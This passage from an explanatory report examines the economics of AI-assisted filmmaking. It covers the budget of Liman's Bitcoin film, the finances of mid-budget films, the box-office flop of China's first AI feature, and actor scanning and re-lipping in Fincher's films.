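Without AI, $70 million might have paid for a film with roughly 23 locations instead of 200. This assumes that $40 million of the $300 million would have gone on the cast, the script and other things that don't depend on the number of locations, leaving $260 million, or $1.3 million for each of the 200 locations. A $70 million film would then have $30 million for locations, enough for about 23. The $40 million is a guess, and locations differ enormously in price, but 23 is plenty for a thriller. On these assumptions, AI gave Liman about 177 more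 locations for the same money rather than saving $230 million.

Those locations may still have decided whether the film got made. Kavanaugh hired the screenwriter Nick Schenk about three years before the set visits, and Acme's other founders joined in early 2025 to set up the studio and the production process. The script existed for perhaps two years before the production process did, which fits the idea that nobody could afford to film it without AI. But scripts often wait that long for ordinary reasons, and Kavanaugh says the team chose AI "very early on". If Liman would have accepted a version with 23 locations, AI changed the film but wasn't needed to get it made.

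The financing also makes *Bitcoin* a poor test of whether AI persuades studios to greenlight films. Lokmat Times' *Pete Davidson, Casey Affleck team up for Bitcoin-based thriller film 'Killing Satoshi'* reported in August 2025 that Kavanaugh's company, Proxima, and Aperture Media Partners were paying for the whole film. The newsletter publisher Puck reported the following month that a significant part of the money was coming from Calvin Ayre, the businessman Davidson plays. Kavanaugh and Ayre both have reasons to back the film besides likely ticket sales, since Kavanaugh's partners could use it to show off their technology and Ayre is a character in it.

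### Where the money and the work went

The production spent little on travel or on building full sets and throwing them away. The crew did not have to wait for lights to be rearranged between scenes. This also saved time for the actors, who were needed for only three weeks. The shoot averaged ten locations a day, which would have been physically impossible on a conventional shoot. In the grey box, a new location required little more than different props and perhaps another platform.

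The method still needs a lot of people, but most of their work is done on computers after the actors have left. TheWrap counted 100 people on the shooting crew, 54 other crew members and 107 cast members. Over 20 days, the shooting crew would have put in about 2,000 working days. If all 55 AI artists work five days a week for the full 30 weeks, they will put in 8,250 working days, about four times as many.

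These artists would account for a small share of the film's $70 million budget. At the median American wage for effects artists, $232 a day, their 8,250 days would cost about $1.9 million. Even if rent, software, higher London rates and profit quadrupled that figure, it would be only about a ninth of the budget. This helps explain how generated locations can cost so much less than real ones. The schedule, however, seems tight. The artists have an average of 41 working days for each location, including every shot set there and every correction. The collapsing tower in the earlier example took 21 days for a single shot. Ordinary rooms and streets are far easier, but a few difficult sequences could use up much of the time.

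The production still paid for a director, well-known actors, a script, costumes, make-up, props and experienced heads of department. Film Stories considers the other core costs modest and assumes that much of the $70 million went on "above the line" talent, mainly the stars, director, writer and producers. No breakdown confirms this, but the artists' wages also suggest it. The cost of converting the showroom is harder to assign, because Acme can reuse the studio. If *Bitcoin*'s budget covered all of it, the next film should be cheaper, but if Acme paid, $70 million understates what it cost to make a film this way for the first time.

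Pitt was talking about films that cost this much, and generating Antarctica with software doesn't lower Affleck's fee, so the A.V. Club's complaint in its reply to Pitt that the film "still cost $70 million" misses his point. The fee does limit how far the method can reduce a budget, because a film with famous actors will still cost tens of millions of dollars even if its locations are almost free.

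### Lost jobs and an imaginary film

Lighting crews lost the most work. TheWrap reports that some of their jobs "weren't relevant to the process", and The A.V. Club says the production eliminated the department and gave its work to AI animators. Garrett Grant, one of Acme's founders, said the company had taken care to keep every crew member "sustained and accounted for", and Gadot spoke of "a broad crew". The crew's size partly supports them, since it is fairly normal for an independent film, though major blockbusters can employ thousands.

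Film Stories answers that the biggest saving was other people's wages, and that the production could have employed dozens more people, perhaps hundreds. The $300 million version would have, but nobody was going to make it, so nobody lost a job on it. Critics who count its missing crew rely on the same hypothetical production as Kavanaugh. A fairer comparison is the $70 million thriller with 23 locations, which would have needed electricians, carpenters, drivers and location staff. Those workers did lose work, but much less than a $230 million saving suggests.

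Kavanaugh's side cannot claim both that the conventional film was never possible and that the producers saved $230 million. If it was never possible, a studio shouldn't expect a similar reduction on a film it already plans to make. The studio would save what it had planned to spend on travel, sets and lighting, minus the cost of the artists whose work replaces them.

### What cast and critics thought

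The people who made the film praise the method. Affleck called the experience "incredible" and said it was more like acting in a Broadway play than in a giant event film, because everyone on set concentrated on the performances. This may be an advantage, since actors on a large production spend much of the day waiting for the crew. But Affleck was promoting a film he stars in, and he was describing the shoot rather than the finished film.

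Lawrence Grey, another of Acme's founders, said that Hollywood colleagues criticised AI in public but accepted privately that it was inevitable. The A.V. Club likened such talk to a cross between marketing and cult propaganda. A week after its set report, TheWrap's *Doug Liman’s AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* described the response as a mix of "outrage, fear and skepticism". The argument resumed at the end of August, when Gadot defended the film on the podcast *Happy Sad Confused*. She said that AI frightened her but that actors would have to work with it or be "out of the game completely". *Gal Godot Starring in Heavily AI-Generated Movie About the Glories of Bitcoin* (Tangermann, 2026) reported widespread mockery online.

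None of these critics had a finished film to judge. The A.V. Club noted in April that the public had seen no footage, and No Film School had found no clips or pictures of the final look. It is still unclear whether the generated places match from shot to shot and whether the added light looks right on the actors' faces. Failures would also affect the budget, because repairs would take more weeks.

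### No known distributor or release date

The producers planned to offer the film to distributors at the Cannes film market in May 2026. On 22 May, Ruimy reported that it had no US distributor and wondered which studio would want it, naming only three small companies as candidates. No sale has become public since. The film was originally planned for release in 2026, but *Gal Gadot Defends Starring in AI Movie With Casey Affleck* (Loving, 2026) still described it as upcoming on 31 August, and it has no announced release date. If post-production kept to its 30-week schedule, it ended by mid-November. The finished film has no reviews or ticket sales yet, so it is too early to judge whether $70 million was a sensible amount to spend on it.

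If distributors stay away, AI may not be the main reason. The story treats Wright's claim to have invented Bitcoin as an open question, although a British court rejected it in 2024 and found that he had forged documents to support it. The cryptocurrency news company Blockworks calls the premise "ridiculous". The script also gives lines to Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Trump, and a distributor might worry about lawsuits even if no computer had altered the actors' faces.

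## Whether cheaper effects would get more mid-budget films financed

Kavanaugh and Ayre had reasons to pay for *Bitcoin* that had little to do with ticket sales. Most studios and financiers back a film because they expect it to earn more than it costs, so cheaper effects can persuade them to finance one only by raising its expected profit.

### How a film earns its money back

Cinemas keep a large part of each ticket's price. Hollywood studios receive 50–60% of it in the United States, roughly 40% in other countries and barely a quarter in China, according to the media analyst Matthew Ball in *What A Century (Plus a Pandemic) Does to Moviegoing*. S&P Global's *Major studios shave film slate costs by 2.8%* (2026) puts average ticket sales for a major-studio film in 2025 at $76.4 million domestically and $111.2 million abroad. At Ball's rates, the studio would have kept 44–48% of the total.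 Studios can keep a larger share when the title is famous. Cinemas took only $400 million of the $1.1 billion that the James Bond film *Skyfall* earned in 2012, according to SlashFilm's *How Movie Box Office Actually Works (And How Everyone Gets Paid)*.

The film later earns money from home viewing, television and streaming services. S&P Global expects the average 2025 film to bring in $228.3 million over its life, so the studio's share of ticket sales would be less than two-fifths of that total.

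The break-even gross is the ticket sales at which a film has repaid its production and marketing costs, after other income is counted:

break-even gross = (production + marketing − other income) ÷ share of ticket sales returned

Suppose a film costs $60 million to produce and $40 million to market, and earns $30 million outside cinemas. If it receives half of its ticket sales, it has to sell (60 + 40 − 30) ÷ 0.5, or $140 million, worth of tickets to break even.

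These are assumptions, but they are close to an average that ArtsJournal quotes from the years when home video was strong. The average studio film then cost $63.6 million to make and $34.4 million to market, and cinemas kept half of ticket sales. It needed nearly $200 million in ticket sales to break even in cinemas alone, and studios relied on home video to cover the shortfall.

S&P Global's figures for Paramount allow a more recent check. The studio's eight films of 2025 cost an average of $91.2 million to produce and $34.7 million to market in the United States. Ticket sales averaged $151.2 million, and S&P Global expects the films to lose about $10.7 million each. If Paramount kept half the ticket money, its other income must be about $40 million a film, after foreign marketing and any remaining costs. In the same proportion to production cost, a $60 million film would bring in $26 million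 of other income. If American marketing still cost $34.7 million, that film would break even at about $137 million in ticket sales. Two expensive films, one of them a *Mission: Impossible* sequel, distort Paramount's averages, so the close match with $140 million is partly luck.

The same check shows why marketing is such a burden for mid-budget films. Advertising a film nationwide costs much the same whether the film cost $60 million or $90 million. If marketing costs fell in proportion to the budget, the $60 million film would break even at about $114 million instead of $137 million. For the ten most profitable films of 2024, brandstofans' *Blockbuster movie economics 101 (and what's changing)* gives an average of $142 million for marketing and distribution, the same as for production.

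The formula treats other income as fixed, although a hit usually sells for more to television and streaming services than a flop does. It also leaves out interest on loans and any share of the takings that a star has negotiated.

### Why the middle range shrank

DVD sales once covered much of the financial risk of making a film. According to a Macmillan textbook, DVD and video made up almost half of the major studios' income from films in the United States. Because a studio gets back only about half of each ticket, every dollar of lost DVD income adds about two dollars to the break-even gross. If a film's income outside cinemas falls from $50 million to $30 million, it needs about $40 million more in ticket sales to break even.

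The actor Matt Damon blamed the collapse in DVD sales for the loss of the dramas he used to make. Follows's *Has the mid-budget drama disappeared?* quotes him on *Behind the Candelabra*, a $23 million film that Hollywood turned down even with Steven Soderbergh directing and Michael Douglas co-starring. Damon thought five companies would have competed for it fifteen years earlier. He added that foreign audiences had become more important, which favours simple stories that depend little on language, and that good writers were moving to television.

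Ball disputes that the studios' preference for franchises, which many people also blame, caused the fall in attendance. North Americans bought 5.1 cinema tickets each in 2002 and fewer than 3.5 in 2019, and much of that fall came before studios turned heavily to franchises. Films outside each year's top 25 accounted for the whole decline. Middle-aged people, the most likely customers for adult dramas, went to the cinema about as often in 2019 as in 2009, but increasingly chose franchise films. This evidence suggests that studios responded to audiences' tastes at least as much as they shaped them. However, Ball's figures can't rule out that some viewers stopped going because studios had stopped making the films they liked.

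Studios have kept making franchise films since then. Luminate's *State of Film Industry 2026* (2026) found that reliance on existing titles was still higher than before, even as original live-action films did better. Luminate's *How Film Franchise Power Shifted in 2025* reports that Warner Bros. depended least on established film franchises among the major studios that year, and S&P Global ranks the studio's films second for profit. But its biggest releases included *A Minecraft Movie*, which is based on a well-known video game.

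Streaming has weakened the cinema habit further. The film researcher Stephen Follows reports in *Why the film business is considerably riskier than it used to be* that the average film now reaches American homes about 37 days after it opens, half the wait before the pandemic and a sixth of the wait in the early 2000s. He argues that people increasingly treat a cinema trip as a special night out, whereas mid-budget films depend on habitual cinemagoers. In surveys of American adults by S&P Global (2025), the share who often went to the cinema fell from 39% in 2019 to 17% in 2025. Those who had cut back mostly blamed the cost.

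Streaming services also buy films, which can remove most of the producer's risk. But if a service buys worldwide rights for a fixed price, the producer gives up the chance of a large profit from a surprise hit. In such a deal, the service bases its decision on the price and the film's possible effect on subscriptions, not on ticket sales, and outsiders rarely see those figures.

### Counting the missing films

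Mid-budget films are hard to count because people define them differently. Damon meant dramas costing $15 million to $60 million, while other definitions range from $30 million or $50 million to $100 million.

The best long-run count is in Follows's *How has the cost of making a movie changed*, which uses published budgets for 5,713 films shown in American and Canadian cinemas. Around 2000, about 4% of releases cost over $100 million, and by 2017 more than 12% did. The proportion costing $50 million to $100 million fell rapidly over the two decades to 2018, with a recovery towards the end.

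Follows did not adjust these budgets for inflation, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. By his figures, a dollar in 1999 was worth $1.53 in 2019. A film that cost $70 million in 1999 would cost $107 million at 2019 prices, so it would count as a blockbuster even though its real budget had not grown. But inflation also pushes cheaper films into the middle range, and a $40 million film would cost $61 million. Inflation probably explains part of the growth in blockbusters and less of the decline in mid-budget films.

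Follows's study of dramas does adjust for inflation. The average drama budget fell from $36.5 million in 1997 to $30.6 million in 2016, with a low of $21.3 million in 2013. The average for romances fell much further, from $52.3 million to $23.1 million. Follows still found plenty of dramas in Damon's range and concluded that Damon had exaggerated a real trend. Experts quoted in a CNN report that KION republished similarly said that mid-budget films had changed rather than vanished.

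More recent evidence conflicts. Industry figures in Statista's *Number of feature movies entering production in the United States* (2022) show a sharp rise in films costing more than $15 million, to 226 in 2021. That category runs from modest dramas to the largest blockbusters, so the figures don't show whether the number of mid-budget films rose. In December 2025, The Ankler's *Hollywood's Two-Tier Economy* reported that studio films costing $50 million to $100 million had "all but gone extinct", and that studios preferred franchise films or ones they could make for $30 million or less. The newsletter based this on conversations with dealmakers, who know what studios are buying but did not provide a count.

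Nobody else has a reliable recent count either. Follows (2025) found in *No-one knows how much movies cost to make anymore* that fewer than 4% of films now have a public budget, and that many of the published figures are wrong. Releases are easier to count. The major studios put out 78 new films and 19 re-releases in 2025, compared with an average of 112 releases a year from 2011 to 2019. Mid-budget films probably account for a disproportionate share of the decline.

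### Results in 2025 and 2026

Soderbergh's spy film *Black Bag* became the standard example of how a mid-budget film can fail. It cost $50 million to $60 million and didn't earn that back, despite good reviews. JoBlo's *Steven Soderbergh worries about fate of mid-budget movies at the B.O* reports that he thought its failure might make studios hesitate over similar films. At that point in 2025, only one of the year's highest-grossing films, the original horror film *Sinners*, had cost less than $100 million. Journalists at the City University of New York (CUNY, 2025) also found weaker results for mid-budget films that year. In October, American and Canadian cinemas had their lowest monthly takings on record outside the pandemic closures.

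Box office revenue in the summer of 2026 was 9% above the $4.35 billion of summer 2019, according to Fortune (2026). Adjusted for inflation, however, the 2019 figure is about $5.7 billion, which puts 2026 about 17% lower. Cinemas had sold 547.1 million tickets by mid-August, compared with 795.9 million in the same period of 2019. OPB's *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing* (2026) attributes the gap between revenue and attendance to higher prices, as the average adult ticket now costs more than $13.

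Several of the year's successes were smaller than the usual blockbuster. The A.V. Club noted that *The Drama* could make $100 million on a modest budget. *We Keep Shouting Out The Odyssey And Spider-Man* (Rawden, 2026) gave much of the credit for the recovery to other films, including *Michael*, *The Devil Wears Prada 2* and *Obsession*. *Obsession*, a horror film that cost about $750,000 (Follows, 2026, *How to make money in film when nobody can predict a hit*), stood out on a holiday weekend when a *Star Wars* film disappointed. But success was uneven. *5 Summer Box Office Stories That Flew Under the Radar* (Chitwood, 2026) counted the new *Scary Movie* among the hits and the comedian Nate Bargatze's film among the flops.

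These results contradict the idea that audiences only want superhero films. They are weaker evidence for financing a $60 million film, because *Obsession* cost only about $750,000, *Michael* had a world-famous singer to attract audiences, and *The Devil Wears Prada 2* followed a popular earlier film. A studio could look at the same results and decide to spend $60 million on eighty low-budget horror films instead.

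### What a saving does to the break-even gross

In the earlier example, effects cost $12 million, or 20% of the $60 million budget. Halving that cost lowers the break-even gross to $128 million, about 9% less. If effects take 40% of the budget, halving their cost lowers the budget to $48 million and the break-even gross to $116 million, about 17% less.

Studios' share of ticket sales doesn't affect these percentages. At a share of 45%, the film with $12 million of effects would have to gross $156 million to break even before the saving and $142 million after it, which is still 9% less. The percentages depend more on what the film earns outside cinemas. If it earns $50 million there instead of $30 million, the same saving lowers the break-even gross by 12%. If it earns only $10 million, the saving lowers it by less than 7%.

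Effects probably take less than 20% of the budget on most mid-budget films. Vitrina gives a range of 20–40% for blockbusters, with 63% for *Avatar*. Follows combined 107 real budgets in *How do film budgets change as they grow?* and found that all post-production took about 7–13%. Post-production normally includes editing and sound as well as effects, though some productions may list part of their effects elsewhere. Vitrina also thinks the effects share of mid-range budgets has already shrunk because of AI, cheaper suppliers and tax incentives. If so, producers are already getting part of the saving Pitt predicted.

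Halving the bill is an optimistic assumption too, since the collapsing tower in the earlier calculation cost only 28% less with a video model. The table applies both savings to three films that each cost $60 million and have the same marketing, other income and share of ticket sales. The 3% for a drama or comedy is a guess that allows for small repairs and a few altered backgrounds.

| Film | Effects bill | Break-even gross if the bill falls 28% | Break-even gross if the bill halves |
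|---|---|---|---|
| Drama or comedy, 3% effects | $1.8 million | $139 million (1% lower) | $138 million (1% lower) |
| Thriller with large set pieces, 20% effects | $12 million | $133 million (5% lower) | $128 million (9% lower) |
| Science fiction, 40% effects | $24 million | $127 million (10% lower) | $116 million (17% lower) |

Estimates for whole films are similar. The Russian broadcaster RT concluded that AI so far saves no more than 10–15% of a feature's budget, according to RuNews24's *ИИ экономит на кино не более 15%* (2026). On a $60 million budget, that would be $6 million to $9 million. The source is weak, but the figure seems plausible for a film with many effects and much too high for a drama.

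The saving may also shrink. Kim Kwang-jip, who runs the South Korean AI studio Studio Meta-K, said that generating a 100-minute film can already cost $366,000 in tokens, the units AI companies bill by. He warned that these companies are selling at a loss to win customers. Фильм Про reports that a tenfold price rise would bring the bill to $3.66 million. For a $60 million film with that much generated footage, the increase would cancel more than half of a $6 million saving. Computing has usually become cheaper over time, so a tenfold rise is far from certain, but a producer planning a film for 2028 can't count on current prices.

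### Which films gain

Science fiction gains most because it has large effects bills and tends to do well after leaving cinemas. Follows examined the real accounts of 82 Hollywood films that cost $30 million to $100 million. Action and science-fiction films relied less on their cinema release than horror, family and romantic films, apparently because people will pay to own a film with spectacle. If the science-fiction film in the table earned $40 million outside cinemas rather than $30 million, halving its effects bill would lower its break-even gross by 20%.

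But lower costs don't make a difficult science-fiction film popular. *District 9* succeeded on $30 million well before generative AI. Follows notes in a discussion of intelligent science fiction that *Annihilation* and *Cloud Atlas* struggled to earn back their costs despite ambitious effects. Cheaper effects would have reduced the losses on films like these and could have turned a small loss into a profit, but no saving in the table is large enough to close a gap of more than a fifth.

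Dramas, romances and comedies gain almost nothing from cheaper effects. In a survey of 68,000 consumers that Stat Significant describes, comedy came second among the genres people wanted to see more of in cinemas. But studios avoid comedies for reasons other than the cost of effects. One may be Damon's point about language, since jokes are often hard to translate.

This is a problem for Pitt's claim, because the mid-budget films people miss most tend to have few effects. Cheaper effects would have saved very little on Plan B's *If Beale Street Could Talk*, a love story set in Harlem. AI could help such films more by generating their locations, as Liman did, though a drama set in a few rooms would save little that way either.

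### Where the money may go instead

A studio that saves $6 million on effects could spend it on more spectacle in the same film instead of making another one. *Does spending more on horror movies lead to bigger profits?* (Follows, 2025) reports a strong link between budget and box office for science fiction and musicals, but not for horror. The link doesn't prove that spending causes success, since studios give more money to projects they already expect to do well. Still, an executive who believes that spending does cause success has a good reason to keep the budget at $60 million and put the savings into a bigger battle scene.

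Stars may take some of the saving. According to The Ankler, a leading actor can still command $20 million, more than three times the saving, while less famous cast members face pressure on their pay. A star's agent who knows that the effects have become cheaper can argue for a higher fee.

Studios may also keep the savings as profit. Total costs for the major studios' films fell by 2.8% in 2025 and profit rose by 36.8%. S&P Global's headline connects the two, but lower costs account for only about $0.46 billion of the extra $1.68 billion in profit, and higher revenue accounts for the rest. S&P Global does not credit AI with the cost reduction, and the 19 low-cost re-releases bring down average spending, which overstates the studios' restraint. The year at least shows that studios can cut costs and still release fewer new films than they used to.

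Pitt did not mention that tax incentives can reduce the savings from cheaper effects. Many governments refund part of what a production spends in their territory. France refunds 30%, or 40% if the production spends more than €2 million on effects there (Follows, 2026, *How the film industry's new shape is an amazing opportunity for filmmakers*). If a producer does all $12 million of effects work in France at the higher rate, it costs $7.2 million after the refund. Halving the bill lowers that to $3.6 million, so the producer saves $3.6 million rather than $6 million, because the refund shrinks along with the spending.

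The incentives can be worth more than the savings from AI. A 30% refund on $40 million of spending brings in $12 million, twice what halving the effects bill would save. But some of the newer schemes don't extend to films in Pitt's budget range. Britain's independent film credit is only for budgets under £23.5 million, and Ireland's higher rate covers spending of up to €20 million.

Rival producers will have the same tools. Follows argues that because good cameras and effects software are cheap, money no longer buys much advantage in creating images and now matters most for talent, marketing and distribution. If a convincing shot of a falling tower costs little, many films will include one, and audiences may stop being impressed. A mid-budget film would then look better than it used to but would not stand out more easily, and its $40 million marketing bill would stay the same.

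Earlier technical changes give some support to the idea that lower costs lead to more films. The economist Joel Waldfogel found that production grew greatly after digital tools made films cheaper to shoot and distribute. Independent films also made up a growing share of the films that audiences and critics valued. *Lights, Camera, Records*, from the United Nations' intellectual property agency (WIPO), says that world film production has reached a record while cinema takings still lag. But digital tools led to many cheap films, and studios moved away from mid-budget films in the same years. Generative AI could well have a similar effect, leading to thousands of new films at $100,000 but few at $60 million.

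### Projects that a small saving could tip

Cheaper effects could get a film financed if the studio was already close to approving it. Suppose a studio expects $134 million in ticket sales from the thriller in the table. It would lose $3 million on a $60 million budget but make $3 million if the budget fell to $54 million. If it expects only $100 million in ticket sales, the saving reduces its loss from $20 million to $14 million, and it would still reject the film. A careful studio will want a profit, not just to break even, but the saving still lowers the ticket sales it needs by $12 million. The number of films made because of AI depends on how many rejected projects were within $12 million of their sales target, and no public data exist on rejected projects.

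A small saving may do more for independent films. Their producers often assemble a budget from several sources, such as advance sales to foreign distributors, tax refunds, bank loans and private investors. A producer who has raised $54 million for a $60 million film can't make it without the last $6 million. The last investor can be the hardest to find and may demand the best terms. If AI cuts the film's cost by 10%, the producer can make it without that investor. This is probably the best argument for Pitt's claim, and it fits both his experience as a producer and what Sarandos said about *Cliff Booth*, though Netflix had no such funding gap.

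Box-office forecasts are too uncertain for the savings to change many decisions at a studio. Follows reviewed forty years of research and 49,834 films and concluded that nobody can predict hits. An executive who thinks a film might gross anything from $50 million to $250 million will not worry much about whether it breaks even at $128 million or $140 million. The smaller budget would reduce the loss if the film fails, but only from $100 million of production and marketing to $94 million.

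Paul Thomas Anderson's *One Battle After Another* shows how large a saving a film can need. It cost around $150 million and made more than $200 million worldwide. An agent told The Ankler that it would have been "a huge success" at $60 million or $80 million and would have looked no different. If its marketing costs and other income had matched the thriller's, it would have needed a budget of $90 million, 40% lower, to break even on $200 million in sales. Marketing a film of its size surely cost more than the thriller's $40 million, so it would have needed an even deeper cut. If effects had taken a fifth of the budget, halving their cost would have saved only $15 million.

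The dealmakers in the same article instead recommend tying people's pay to how well the film does. If a star accepts $10 million upfront rather than $20 million, plus a share of any profit, the initial budget falls by $10 million, which is more than AI saves in the thriller example.

Inexpensive films can also lose money if too few people want to see them. Amazon MGM's eight cinema releases of 2025 cost an average of $21.2 million to produce, about half the low end of Pitt's range, and averaged $27.6 million in ticket sales. S&P Global expects them to make a small loss together, even though one of them, *A Working Man*, should earn $54.2 million in profit.

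### Whether audiences will pay for AI on screen

All these calculations assume that AI does not put anyone off buying a ticket. *Sanxingdui: Future Past* (also called *Sanxingdui: Future Memories*), the first fully AI-made feature to open in Chinese cinemas, is a discouraging precedent. The science-fiction thriller is about an archaeologist who has to save a future world enslaved by AI. Bona Film Group made it with video tools from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and won permission to release it in April 2026. Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China's First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026) reports that regulators classified it as animation because they had no category for AI films.

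The film opened on 23 October with more than 10,000 screenings planned for the day. The New Indian Express' *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026) put advance sales by that morning at 80,000 yuan, or about $12,000. The cheapest tickets cost 20 yuan, so cinemas had sold at most 4,000, fewer than one for every two screenings. According to Ganglani's *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (2026), the film did better than the ticketing company Maoyan had forecast but took only about $180,000 by the following Monday, against a budget of $1.5 million. Even if marketing had been free and Bona had received half of all ticket revenue, it would have needed $3 million in ticket sales to break even. By November, the film had not earned enough to cover the cost of its AI tokens, according to TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops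 at the box office* (2026).

The film had a small budget of $1.5 million, and AI generated all its actors, voices and settings, but nearly 100 people still worked on it for more than two years.

The film may have failed partly for reasons unrelated to AI itself. Iris Yang, who attended a free preview, said the film wasn't good enough to pay for but that she would probably buy a ticket if AI could match *Avatar*. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese cinema at the University of Southern California, told *Fortune* that the public was highly sceptical of AI in major features but generally accepted it in short films. Viewing figures support his point about short films. AI-made short dramas on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had more than 200 billion views in September, and AI generated over 95% of the roughly 120,000 microdramas that China released in the first quarter of 2026, some of which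 cost as little as $3,000.

Chinese viewers therefore accept AI when it is free, brief and on a phone, but they did not want to pay cinema prices for one film that many of them thought was poor. The film had no human stars, unlike anything Pitt has proposed, and a single flop can't show how people would respond to a Brad Pitt thriller with an AI-made avalanche. The loss may still affect financing. Rosen expects it to make others who are considering AI features more cautious.

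Audiences outside China also show signs of resistance. TechRadar's *'There is nothing like human'* describes audiences turning against AI films while Hollywood invests in them, and Фильм Про, summarising a feature in *Variety*, reports that the industry is much more willing to use AI than viewers are to watch the results. What people say about AI in general may not predict which films they watch, especially if they can't tell which shots it helped to make.

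A little resistance from audiences would cancel the saving. If the thriller would otherwise have sold $140 million in tickets, losing just under 9% of those sales would wipe out the gain from halving its effects bill. With the 28% saving, a loss of about 5% would be enough. Directors therefore have some reason not to talk about the tools. Ben Affleck said at a Bloomberg event that he had used AI "for lots of things" in *Animals*, the crime thriller that Netflix released on 9 October. He was reluctant to say which, because films are supposed to create an illusion of reality. As a Netflix film, *Animals* has no ticket sales that could show whether the admission hurt it.

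## Scanning actors and altering their filmed performances

Affleck would not say which parts of *Animals* used AI. David Fincher was much more open about his film with Pitt, *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*. In interviews in November 2026, he described placing scanned actors in a beach scene that the crew had filmed without them, and changing actors' mouth movements to fit lines from other takes.

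Scanning actors was routine long before generative AI, and Pitt's most famous digital face dates from 2008. Re-lipping, which changes an actor's filmed mouth movements to match a different recording of the line, became practical for feature films much more recently.

### From photographs to a digital double

For a body scan, an actor usually stands inside a cage of cameras, often more than a hundred, that all take a picture at the same instant. Software looks for details that appear in several pictures, such as a mole or the corner of an eye. The operators have already measured where each camera is, so the software can calculate where each detail lies in space. For two cameras side by side, pointing the same way, the formula is:

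Z = f · B ÷ d

Z is the distance to the mole, f is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and d is how many pixels the mole shifts between the two pictures. If the cameras are 20 centimetres apart and f is 8,000 pixels, a mole that shifts by 1,600 pixels is one metre away. An error of one pixel would misplace it by about 0.6 millimetres, enough to distort a fine wrinkle. Good systems therefore match details to a fraction of a pixel and combine the results from many cameras.

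The software repeats this for millions of points and joins them into a mesh of tiny triangles. The crew also photographs the skin under polarised light, to separate the surface shine from the colour beneath, and under lights from several directions, to bring out the pores. Artists need this information because the double has to look right in whatever light the shot requires. Hair and eyes scan badly because strands hide one another and the front of the eye is transparent, so artists normally build both separately.

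The result is still a statue. To make it move, artists add a rig, a digital skeleton with rules for how the skin follows each joint. For the face, the actor holds dozens of expressions in front of the cameras, and the rig mixes them:

F = N + w₁(E₁ − N) + w₂(E₂ − N) + …

F is the finished face, N is the neutral face, each E is a scanned expression, and each w is a strength from 0 to 1. If an artist sets the smile's strength to 0.5, every point on the face moves halfway from neutral to the scanned smile. Animation software often shows these strengths as sliders, a word Fincher later used in his own defence.

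An animator can move the sliders by hand, or the actor can supply the movement through performance capture, in which cameras record the actor's face and body and software converts the footage into joint angles and slider settings. Artists then place the double in the shot with the same tracking, lighting, rendering and compositing used for the collapsing tower. Their job is much easier when the double is far from the camera, because a walking figure 200 pixels tall on screen has a head only about 25 pixels high.

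A scan records how an actor looked on one day and, if the session included expressions, how far the face can stretch. It contains no voice or timing. It doesn't show whether or when Pitt would smile at a line, so someone or something else has to supply the acting. Scans go out of date as an actor ages, but old ones can be valuable for de-aging. The scans Pitt had destroyed would have shown artists how he looked at younger ages.

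### Pitt's aged head in *Benjamin Button*

In Fincher's *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008), Pitt plays a man who is born old and grows younger. Early in the story, Benjamin has a small, frail body and Pitt's face as it might look in his eighties. In an interview with the critic Amy Taubin for *Film Comment*, Fincher explained how those scenes were made without Pitt on set.

Three smaller actors, Peter Badalamenti, Robert Towers and Tom Everett, played the body in turn. Fincher chose takes based on how the actors moved and where they were looking. The crew hid three or four extra cameras around the house to record the exact position of each actor's head. The distance from the temples to the collarbones had to stay constant so that the neck wouldn't appear to stretch.

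Fincher then edited the whole film with a black dot over Benjamin's head. He could rearrange the dialogue freely because nobody had yet decided how Benjamin's lips would move. Pitt watched this version and asked for changes, such as more time for a particular moment. Fincher finished the cut in about May 2007, and the effects company Digital Domain began erasing the actors' heads.

Pitt performed the face afterwards, over about five days on a capture stage. He watched each scene on a monitor, with Benjamin's hat and body visible but no face, and acted along while the crew recorded his voice for the finished film. The software kept only his facial movements, because the other actors had already determined how Benjamin's head moved. His expressions animated a digital head based on Digital Domain's scan of a sculpture of Pitt as an 85-year-old. Fincher called the head a "soft-puppet" and Pitt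 its puppeteer.

Digital Domain's Ed Ulbrich said in a talk the following year that the work had taken 155 people two years. They produced about 325 shots with the digital head. If all 155 people had worked on it throughout, each shot would have taken nearly a year of one person's time. The true figure must be lower, since people join and leave a project, but it was far more than the 30 days assumed for the tower.

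Much of that effort went into inventing the method. Digital Domain had first tried it on a popcorn commercial, which Fincher said cost millions of dollars and showed "horrible" skin and hair. Animators had also set much of the facial movement by hand. Fincher admired their skill but thought their additions hid the actor. He told Taubin that they could produce a consistent character, "but you can't make it look like Brad Pitt".

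Fincher couldn't afford digital heads for Benjamin's childhood, even with a budget he put at $140 million or $150 million, so he cast boys instead. For Benjamin at 12, his team made the young actor's ears smaller, to resemble Pitt's, and gave him Pitt's voice. Fincher was combining one person's face with another's voice 18 years before *Cliff Booth*.

### What Fincher confirmed about *Cliff Booth*

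The new film is set in 1977, and Pitt produced it with Ceán Chaffin. Netflix scheduled a two-week run in IMAX cinemas from 25 November and streaming from 23 December, according to Iversen (2026) in *David Fincher’s Newest Film Will Premiere in IMAX Before Debuting on Netflix*.

On the day it opened, The Ringer's podcast *The Big Picture* released an interview in which Fincher discussed re-lipping. *David Fincher Is All In On A.I. In Filmmaking* (Franklin, 2026) quotes the main passage. If Fincher liked an actor's face in one take and the voice in another, he put the better sound over the better picture, even when the lips didn't match. He then looked for a place to cut away from the speaker, and if he couldn't find one, AI could "re-lip that thing". He compared the process to working with plasticine rather than marble.

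Lip-sync software generally breaks the recorded dialogue into short sounds and predicts a mouth shape for each, such as closed lips for a "b" or rounded lips for an "o". A model then generates the lower part of the face in every frame, using other footage of the actor as a reference for the teeth and skin. A mask keeps the rest of the picture unchanged. The timing has to be precise because the lips may close for only two or three frames on a "b".

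Re-lipping changes an actor's mouth on screen to fit the voice, whereas in the older method, automated dialogue replacement (ADR) or looping, the actor returns after filming and says the line again in time with the picture. Fincher said ADR made up "maybe five percent" of *Cliff Booth* and took four or five days. He didn't say how much ADR he would have needed without AI, so the figure doesn't show what AI saved. He also said his team found a way to combine the takes "in most cases", but those cases include cutaways, so the number of re-lipped shots is unknown.

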